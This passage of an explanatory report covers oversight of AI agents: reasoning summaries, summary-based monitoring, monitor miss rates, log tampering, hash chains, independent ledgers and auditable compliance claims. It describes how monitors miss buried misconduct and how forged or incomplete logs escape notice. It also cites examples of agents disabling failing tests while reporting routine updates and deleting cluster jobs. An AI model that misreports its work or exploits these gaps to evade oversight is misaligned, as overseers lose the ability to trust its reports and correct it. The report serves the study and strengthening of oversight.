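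There is very little direct evidence on this point. Li and colleagues tested only levels I and II and left the effects of summarizing to future work. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking but gives no measurement. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's scores on reasoning without the raw text. For the same reason, outsiders can't compare a summary with its source.

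Researchers could summarize the raw reasoning of an open-weight model and count how many hints, doubts and reversals survive. That would give a rough estimate of what summaries leave out, but it wouldn't test a particular provider's summarizing model or prompt. Providers have both the raw reasoning and the summaries, so they could publish how often these details survive. Until they do, the experiments on certainty and repeated rewriting are the best guide, and they suggest that hedges are among the details most likely to be lost.

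### What summaries do to readers

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people a summary of an AI's reasoning didn't help them judge its answers. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to its design before they collected the data. Each of the 559 participants solved ten reasoning problems in the style of a law-school entrance test with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another read the full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning beside each answer.

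People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use than people who saw only answers, but solved the problems no better. With one open-weight model that produced long reasoning, people who read all of it did worse. Every group substantially overestimated its own performance. Full reasoning and summaries appeared at different moments, so differences between those two groups may partly reflect timing. This doesn't affect the finding that summaries came with more trust but no more accuracy, which rests on the comparison with people who saw only answers.

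Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Answers they accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
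| Nothing else | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| The full reasoning | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 57.3% | 60.4% |

The summary made almost no difference. The 2.4-point improvement is about five judgements out of 200, which could easily be chance. Fernandes and colleagues also found that summaries don't noticeably help people, but this study offers little sign that they make people accept more answers. Readers may report more trust without acting on it. GPT-4o-mini wrote these summaries, so providers' own summaries might have a different effect.

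Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their totals only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers, while their acceptance of wrong ones stayed at a little over half. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

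Showing people arguments for and against the answer worked as well as showing them the full reasoning, and it didn't make them more inclined to agree. An agent's closing report could use the same format. The report on the refund run would list "one test is disabled, so partial refunds may be wrong" alongside "the rounding is fixed". But the participants were judging exam answers, and an agent can list only the objections it has noticed and may not disclose all of them.

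## Monitoring agents through summaries

A developer's safety staff have far more runs to judge than anyone could read, so some work from summaries of summaries. Anthropic adopted this approach for an October 2024 feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. The company expected spam and fraud but also wanted to notice misuse that nobody had predicted. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method.

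### From one interaction to a usage report

Hierarchical summarization works like this:

1. A model reads one interaction, meaning everything that went to Claude and everything Claude returned. This can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The model condenses it to a few hundred tokens under a fixed structure, which covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
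2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down what the user did, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a harm rating, using levels and examples that staff put in its prompt. These ratings determine which reports go to a person.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited originals and a random sample of others.

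For example, if 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each are summarized in 400 tokens each, the model writing the usage report reads 120,000 tokens instead of 60 million. The report is then a summary of summaries and can't recover anything the interaction summaries left out. The citations and the random sample let the reviewer go back to the original interactions, but only for users whose reports already look suspicious.

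### Summaries after a first check

By April 2026, Anthropic was using summaries differently to monitor its own staff's agents. Its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes monitors that read the original text first. Summaries are used only after a monitor flags something.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activity | Customers using the computer feature | Agents inside Anthropic |
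| What reads the original first | A model that summarises it | A model that flags suspicious conduct |
| Purpose of the summaries | Finding harm | Choosing which flagged cases people should see |
| What people read | Usage reports, then some originals | About 30 transcript summaries a week from the main monitor, and about 50 full transcripts a week overall |

The main monitor, which reads both prompts and replies, flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. A filter then removed 95% of the flags. At those rates, 100,000 exchanges would produce 1,000 flags, and 50 would remain after filtering.

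With this order, a bad summary can't stop the monitor from noticing misconduct, but a person may still never learn about it. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitors flagged both, but the later stage passed neither on to researchers, probably because it prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI also has models read the originals. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the same basic arrangement at both companies. Monitors review transcripts after the agents have acted, and people judge what the monitors flag.

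How much traffic a monitor reads can matter more than how good its summaries are. Anthropic's main monitor sampled a quarter of the exchanges that contained actions from its most common harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that reads one exchange in 500 will usually miss a single bad one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

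### Patterns that no single interaction shows

Summaries are most useful when the harm lies in a pattern of requests. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but one who asks hundreds of times may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately would rate every click harmless, while a usage report can describe the clicks together.

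*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jobs broken into innocent-looking steps, tested small safety classifiers on the written steps before any agent had carried them out. Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 4.1% of the jobs when it saw only the first step and 27.0% when it saw all the steps, which still left nearly three quarters of the jobs undetected.

Anthropic's summariser could also flag harms that nobody had listed. Its prompt described known kinds of misuse and included an instruction to flag anything else overtly harmful. The summariser flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the prompt didn't explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on listed harms might have missed them. This one example shows that the method can find unlisted harms, but not how often it does.

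Monitoring through summaries can tolerate some lost detail when the harmful behaviour is repeated. If a click farm uses 40 sessions and the summaries omit the telltale detail in half of them, the other 20 still reach the usage report. A single bad summary can hide a harmful act that happens only once. Repetition doesn't help if the summariser makes the same mistake every time. If 30 coding agents at the online shop each disable a test, and every summary reads "updated one test", the usage report will describe routine maintenance.

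### What the 96% and 98% prove

Anthropic's Safeguards staff compared the interaction summaries with the originals. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important). The top two ratings counted as good enough. Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough.

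People compared the summaries with the originals, so this is good evidence that the typical summary was sound. It is much weaker evidence about rare harmful cases. At 98% completeness, 200 of every 10,000 summaries are incomplete, and if only one of those 10,000 interactions is harmful, its summary may be among the 200.

If omissions were random, the chance of losing the harmful interaction would be only 2%. But omissions may be more likely in harmful cases, for instance because the harm occupies one line of a long, otherwise routine session. This would hardly change the average, since a summariser that handled all 9,999 harmless interactions perfectly and lost the harmful one would score 99.99% for completeness.

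An overseer therefore needs the miss rate among harmful cases, m. If a test of n independent harmful cases finds no misses, the chance of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 5%, the test needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires n = 59. One miss raises the requirement to 93 cases, and two misses raise it to 124. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases with no miss.

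Random sampling would rarely supply that many. If one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, raters would have to read about 590,000 to find 59. Developers therefore have to plant harmful cases, and the result applies only to cases like the planted ones. Anthropic's check covered a varied sample that included deliberate misuse by its own testers. But Sumers and colleagues don't report how many summaries were rated or how many were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate a bound.

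The 2026 report gives numbers for one test of the stage that filters and summarises flagged cases. Anthropic inserted five harmful transcripts that staff had written during an exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and four reached the end. With one miss in five, the true miss rate could be as high as 66% at the same level of confidence. If all five had reached the end, it could still have been as high as 45%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many harmful cases they miss.

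Usage reports are harder to check than interaction summaries. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm ratings with reviewers' judgements and describe the reports as highly reliable. But the reviewers began with the report and opened the original interactions only if it suggested a violation. If an interaction summary had omitted the harm, the report would show no violation, and the reviewer's agreement would count as a success. This procedure can detect false reports of harm much better than omissions.

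### An outside test

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarization on CUAHarm, a public benchmark. It includes 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data, for agents with full control of a computer. After each step, a monitor judged whether the task was malicious.

In the first version of the paper, the monitors' average accuracy was 72%. Hierarchical summaries raised the detection rate by 3.9 percentage points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored an agent based on the same model. That is two more detections in 52 jobs, which could easily be chance.

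The "accuracy" figure is also only a detection rate, because every job in the calculation was harmful. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

Later results add GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents and Claude 4 Sonnet as a monitor. The detection rate averages about 77% across all 36 pairings of monitor and agent. GPT-4o was the best monitor, at 81%, ahead of the newer Claude 4 Sonnet at 76%. These models are all out of date now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

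CUAHarm also barely tested the method's main strength, which is finding patterns across hundreds of interactions. Each run lasted at most 15 steps by default, and the harm was in that one run, so there was no such pattern to find. The small gain is therefore little evidence about how well the method detects click farms, but it is a reason not to expect summaries to expose a single harmful run.

A summary may need to preserve even small details, as one of the paper's examples shows. An agent copied pictures into an upload folder so that someone could later take them without permission. One monitor received the agent's reasoning, which described the task as a "stealthy" transfer, and flagged the run. Another received only the commands and classified them as ordinary file management. A summary reading "copied the pictures to the upload folder" would mislead a reader in the same way.

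### Long transcripts or lossy summaries

Reading the original isn't a safe alternative if the monitor overlooks things in long texts. *Classifier Context Rot* tested three models that were at the frontier in early 2026, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. It found that the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work came first. They had the most difficulty when the action was in the middle.

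Anthropic found a similar problem with its own monitors. The table shows how often they detected misconduct in a difficult set of 20 transcripts, each tested three times.

| Harmless text added | Monitor that answers at once | Monitor that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

Anthropic considers the last row less typical of its real system, which checks a transcript many times as it grows. On a different set of internal cases, the monitor that reasons first detected 87% of them with either 200,000 or 400,000 added tokens, so added length doesn't always lower detection this much.

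The choice between a long original and a short summary comes down to which loses more. Let d(long) be the share of dangerous actions that a monitor detects in the full transcript, d(short) the share it detects in a short text, and s the share that survive in the summary. The summary is better when

s × d(short) > d(long)

The monitor that reasons first catches 87% of dangerous actions in short transcripts and 32% in the longest ones. It would therefore catch more by reading summaries of the longest transcripts if the summaries preserve more than 37% of the dangerous actions. When the extra text comes only before the misconduct, the summaries have to preserve more than 72%. These thresholds are rough because they ignore false alarms and assume that an action is as easy to recognise in a summary as in a short transcript.

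It also hides a difficulty for summaries, because the model that writes the summary has to read the same long transcript and may overlook the same line. If d(long) is poor, s may be poor too. Splitting the transcript into sections would make it easier to summarise, but a monitor could also read those sections directly.

Checking the transcript repeatedly is close to that second option. In *Classifier Context Rot*, more frequent checks gave the monitor a chance to catch an action while it was still near the end of the text. Reminders after every tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens on each side. The study tested only actions confined to a short stretch of the transcript. Harm spread across a whole session might be harder to detect by either method.

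A monitor that works on short sessions may not work on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on invented agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had enough information to tell good sessions from bad, two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. When the transcript lacked that information, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Similarly, a reader can't tell good sessions from bad using a summary that omits the decisive fact, however short and clear it is.

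The most direct comparison would give the same monitor the same agent transcripts, once in full and once in summary. CUAHarm's single pairing comes close, but two extra detections are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues found that summarizing company filings often changed a model's verdict. This supports the worry about summaries, but the changed verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, and the study didn't measure how summaries affect the monitoring of agents.

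A monitor can also use both the original transcript and a compressed version of it. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the research tool of the same name, describes a detector that does this. One part compresses the whole transcript into internal values that represent signs of risk, and another uses those values as a guide when judging the original. The detector beat strong alternatives on three benchmarks, by up to 12.6 percentage points, which suggests that compression can help when it adds to the original instead of replacing it. But the compressed version isn't text, so a person can't read it to find out what it left out.

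### Making a summary checkable

Citations let a reviewer check the claims in a usage report. This protects users from accusations the summariser invented, which matters at a company that banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Citations do much less about omissions, because a model won't cite an interaction it overlooked.

Quoted evidence is easier to check than a paraphrase because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the log. Quoting also keeps a hedged claim, such as "probably unrelated", from being reported as a finding, as long as the quote includes the hedge.

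However, requiring quotes can increase false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour. When the models had to quote evidence for a positive verdict, they missed fewer explicit safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encourages models to read too much into text that is easy to quote.

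Quotes helped little when a misleading hint had gradually distorted a model's reasoning, because the evidence was spread across the text. These experiments tested verdicts rather than summaries, but a summariser that has to support each claim with a quote could have the same problem. A disabled test would be easier to quote than a slow change in an agent's reasoning.

Random sampling can detect misconduct that the summariser failed to mention, but it is likely to miss isolated acts. Suppose a reviewer opens 20 of a user's 400 interactions at random. If 40 of the 400 are harmful, the reviewer has about an 88% chance of opening at least one. If only one is harmful, the chance is 5%.

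The sample also has to include users whose reports look clean, because otherwise reviewers can't measure how many harmful users the system misses. But then staff read the conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything, which conflicts with privacy, one of the reasons Anthropic gave for using summaries. Reviewers could reduce the conflict by sampling internal runs more heavily than customers' conversations.

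**Access to the originals** lets investigators search for things that nobody was looking for when the summaries were written. In 2026, Anthropic searched for evaluations in which its models had unintentionally gained internet access. Its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million stored transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A summarizer working in January would have had little reason to record those addresses.

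Original transcripts can also make up for alerts that a system never stored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting for internal use had stopped the system from blocking dangerous biological content and from logging flags. Because the transcripts still existed, Anthropic could later run Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.

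None of these checks works on a run that left no log. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which the company neither logged an employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster. One of the agent's subagents deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about it from the damage.

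## Checking a log against an independent record

Going back to the original log only helps an overseer if the log is accurate, and in most agent systems the harness is the only software that writes it. A company can seal the log so that later changes are detectable, or keep a separate record of the run and compare the two. Sealing is easier to add, but it doesn't show that the log was accurate or complete to begin with.

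### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it. In the system that Shaw tested, the rule is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry number i in a fixed format, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.

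A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Original log | Recalculated after an edit | Middle entry never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests, one failed | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Disabled test | 31 | 30 ("Updated test") | |
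| Ran tests, none failed | 35 | 28 | 37 |

Suppose someone changes "disabled" to "updated" after the run. The log still contains the fingerprint 31, but anyone who recalculates it gets 30, and the next entry's fingerprint no longer matches either. Someone could easily get around the toy rule, because any other entry with twelve letters would give the same fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

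If the harness never wrote the middle entry, the log has two entries, with fingerprints 17 and 37. Both fingerprints are correct, so the chain verifies, and nothing in it shows that an entry is missing. The chain protects what auditors call integrity (nobody has changed the entries) but not completeness (every event has an entry).

A chain can also fail to protect integrity. Someone who controls the whole file can edit the middle entry and replace the stored fingerprints with 30 and 28. The usual defence is anchoring, in which the company regularly gives its latest fingerprint to an outsider. An outsider who had already received 35 would notice that the log now ends in 28.

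Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ways of protecting a log by tampering with one of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final event because no later entry depended on it. Grouping the events into batches of 100 and storing a fingerprint of each batch exposed those changes too. But a company could keep two versions of a log, both valid, and show a different one to each auditor. The researchers detected this only when they had recorded the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

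Anchoring does not protect the newest entries until the next fingerprint goes out. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred events at a time had not yet reached a signed checkpoint, so a dishonest administrator could have deleted them unnoticed. A crash can also remove entries unnoticed, as when Shaw's database lost seven decisions but the chain still verified. Shaw found those losses by comparing the chain with the clients' own notes of the answers they had received.

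### What agent software keeps

None of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no append-only log, which software adds to but never rewrites. The other three had one, but the harness wrote it. One of those three also calculated a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, of its own log.

A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no such record. People rechecked a sample of 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26. That was just below the 80% agreement the researchers had set as their threshold in advance, so they dropped their claims about those properties. The sample didn't include the main finding, so the only evidence for it is the two models' audits. The audit needed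 public source code, so it covers OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code.

To find out how much a hash chain would add, the researchers built one into a harness called aider and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, with the claim that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and "every test passes". All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

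SWE-agent's logs had gaps even without any interference. Of 28 unmodified runs with the model GPT-5.5, 19 left a log that lacked at least one of the model's tool calls. Across all 28 runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls in replies that contained several calls, and another 14 had a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

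SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so the logs mostly lacked attempted actions rather than completed ones. An investigator may still need to know about the attempts. If an agent tried to delete a database, had its reply rejected because of a formatting error and then did something harmless, the log would show only the harmless step.

Of the study's 365 unaltered logs, 33 had an error that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. An automatic check found misleading errors in 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5 (the check missed four of the 19 incomplete logs). A developer who tests a harness with one model therefore can't assume that it will log another model's work equally well.

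### Can a reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues also measured how much readers can learn from a log alone. Five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, producing 140 logs. Three models read the logs and answered questions about each run, quoting the passages they relied on. The models also received the failing test's error from before the run and the code diff from after it, neither of which the harness had written.

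A program then traced each quotation to its author and counted it as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it accepts tool output that the harness had stored and could have changed.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
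| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault in the code, at least by the majority verdict of three grading models. Under the strictest grader, the rates were 72%, 49% and 59%. Readers who saw only the finished code named the fault in at most 17% of runs, so logs are clearly useful. But the two outside items accounted for much of this success. Given only those items, Sonnet 5 still named the fault in 64% of runs.

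All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Sonnet 5 had also driven the agents in these runs, which may have helped it read them. When it read runs driven by GPT-5.5, it overrated its evidence by 30 points instead of 18. An overseer who asks a model how well its conclusion is supported should therefore expect an overconfident answer.

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 logs. Gemini flagged most of the altered logs but also two in five of the clean ones. Sonnet 5 was the most useful reader and flagged about half of the alterations. Twenty volunteers did worse. Three of them judged each log, and a majority of the three noticed 37% of the alterations, including only 7 of the 28 changed entries.

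The researchers had refined their method of forgery until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Less careful changes should be easier to notice, though larger ones weren't.

Even with Sonnet 5's low rate of false alarms, most of the logs it flagged would be clean if tampering were rare. If 100 of 10,000 logs were altered, Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 of those and about 515 clean logs, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

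Neither Sonnet 5 nor DeepSeek could reliably tell when aider had left a reply out of its log. When the researchers asked whether a log was a faithful account, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Sonnet 5 did reject all 14 logs with the false paragraph about passing tests. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, which is what most overseers ask, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

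### Comparing two records of one run

A harness has to send requests to the model and act on a computer, and software outside the harness can monitor both. Dai and colleagues routed all the model traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages on and keeps a copy of each. A separate program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. It later also recorded each process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process finished successfully. The researchers call the combined record a ledger, and the harness can't write to it.

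A program then compares the ledger with the log in both directions:

- Anything in the ledger but not in the log is an omission.
- Anything in the log but not in the ledger is a fabrication or an alteration.

Suppose that in the refund run, the harness rejected the reply in which the agent first asked to skip the test. The log would lack that reply, but the proxy would have a copy, so the program would report it as missing. If the harness logged "42 passed" for the test run that had one failure, the program would also report that the ledger has no such line.

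Each log format needs its own set of rules, 15 to 26 lines long, for dividing the log into messages, tool calls and results. The rules also have to exempt text that the harness itself legitimately writes, such as an error message. The rest of the system is about 230 lines of code.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False logs written by aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
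| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three formats | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more formats | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| False test results shown to the model as well | 11 of 11 | 0 of 14 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before those runs existed. In the test with DeepSeek, they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the logs. With only the earlier exemptions, the program would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, mostly for one harmless reason. A company that sets up such a system for a new harness should probably expect similar false alarms until it has tuned the rules.

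The two added formats, from the harnesses cline and opencode, used the same fixed rules. The original scoring program couldn't read opencode's exported database and counted only 3 of its 8 omissions. The total of 52 uses a corrected reading that finds all 8.

The program reported problems in 15 of the 84 clean logs, but these were true alarms about SWE-agent's missing tool calls. It also flagged all 199 clean logs that were compared with the ledger of a different run, so loose rules don't explain the lack of false alarms.

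The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try 100 times to insert a false entry that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. All 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how often the agent had said it. If an agent truthfully reported "all tests pass" in the morning, a false entry could repeat the report in the afternoon without being caught. The researchers repaired a stricter version after the first round of 50 attempts. It caught all 50 in the next round, but also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from cline.

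A harness could also put false information in both the model's input and the log. The researchers built one that changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The proxy recorded the false pass because that was what the harness had sent to the model. But the outside recorder had captured the test process's failing exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

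### What the comparison can't see

The last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. One of the two alterations missed in the main test was in such a result, where the forged log changed "FAILED" to "PASSED". An exit code can expose that change, but it wouldn't reveal most others. It also doesn't reliably show that a test was skipped. In the refund run, the last test run would end successfully because the agent had disabled the test that failed, but the ledger would still contain the edit to the test file.

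The comparison also doesn't cover the user's prompts, and one of the fabrications it missed was in a prompt. This could matter a great deal in a dispute, because a false line in which the developer tells the agent to skip any failing test would make action 7 look authorised.

Even when the ledger matches the log, the agent's own statements may be false, including any remark that a test is out of date. Giving the reader models the ledger along with the log barely changed how often they named the fault. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words.

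The program looks for the same words in both records, ignoring differences in spacing and formatting codes. It can therefore check a log but not a summary that rewords it, so someone would still have to check the shop's daily digest another way.

The experiments covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how many false alarms the comparison would raise on agents that work for days, compact their memory and launch subagents. Dai and colleagues also confined the GPT-5.5 runs so that the proxy was the only route to the network, and no outside connection succeeded. An agent with open internet access could take actions that the recorder doesn't capture.

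### Claims that records can settle

An independent record is only useful if someone knows what to look for in it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from the statements that companies make, such as "a person approves every external email", and asks what it would take to check them. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version
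- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The method comes from assurance work, where an auditor checks an organisation's statement about something other than its past accounts. Before accepting a job, the auditor makes sure that there are suitable criteria for judging the statement and that the evidence can be obtained. The statement "Our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions, so an auditor would decline the job before looking at any logs.

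An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish even one violation. It is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record. Han gives the verdict "unknown" when evidence is incomplete, for the same reason.

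Zhao's worked example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao narrows the firm's statement about external emails to the claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, or permission, that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint before the agent sends the email.

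The claim relies on three records. The agent writes its own log, a server run by the identity team records each grant, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery. Zhao then considers the claim under five states of the evidence.

| Evidence | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | The agent may email any address, and an approval step is switched on | Claim undecidable |
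| Email 19 | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant beforehand | This email complied |
| Email 23 | Someone clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Claim contradicted |
| Email 31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
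| An extra email | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three | This email undecidable |

Email 23 is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. Someone did click to confirm it, but the agent's own software recorded that click, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. The firm's statement about its approvals was therefore wrong, though the user may still have wanted to send the email.

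A grant for email 31 may have been in the log that the firm lost. A careless auditor might report a violation because the surviving records contain no grant. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The extra email shows why a signature isn't enough, since the agent's log passes every check on its three entries. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the fourth one.

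Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In both, an agent sends two approved emails, a and b, and logs them. In the first, it also sends an unapproved email, c, and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim that the agent sent only approved emails is true only in the second. Any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict for both, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the signed entries are also identical. An independent gateway's record distinguishes the histories, because it contains c only in the first.

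This makes a claim much harder to support than to contradict. A single violation contradicts the claim, as long as the grant log is complete. Supporting it requires records that would have revealed any violation, wherever it occurred.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from the log but never add false ones, and that the independent records are accurate. Dai and colleagues showed how easily a harness can break the first assumption, so an auditor should check an entry about a grant, for example, against the server before accepting it. Zhao constructed the example for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real firm.

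The online shop could use this method with records it probably already has. It might claim that in October no agent disabled a test without a developer's approval. The site that stores the shop's code keeps its own history of submitted changes, which the harness doesn't write. Even if the harness had omitted action 7 from its log, the disabled test would be in the submitted code. An auditor could list every test disabled in October and look for the matching approvals. This wouldn't detect an agent that disabled a test and restored it before submitting, so the claim would have to be limited to submitted code.

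### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but the requirement doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent at an online shop probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

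According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act requires these logs to provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Zhao points out that this doesn't determine which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log written only by the harness may therefore meet this standard, even if nobody outside can check it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering either.

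Logs usually cover system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. The email example has the same problem. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much, but a log of clicks on "confirm" doesn't show that they did either.

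Technical standards may fill some of these gaps before the duty begins. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions would require tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields would know that the agent sent an email but not whether the approval covered that email.

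Zhao suggests that such guidance ask each company to name an independent writer for every kind of consequential action, and to routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's log. A company can do this before the law requires it.

### Cost, privacy and trust

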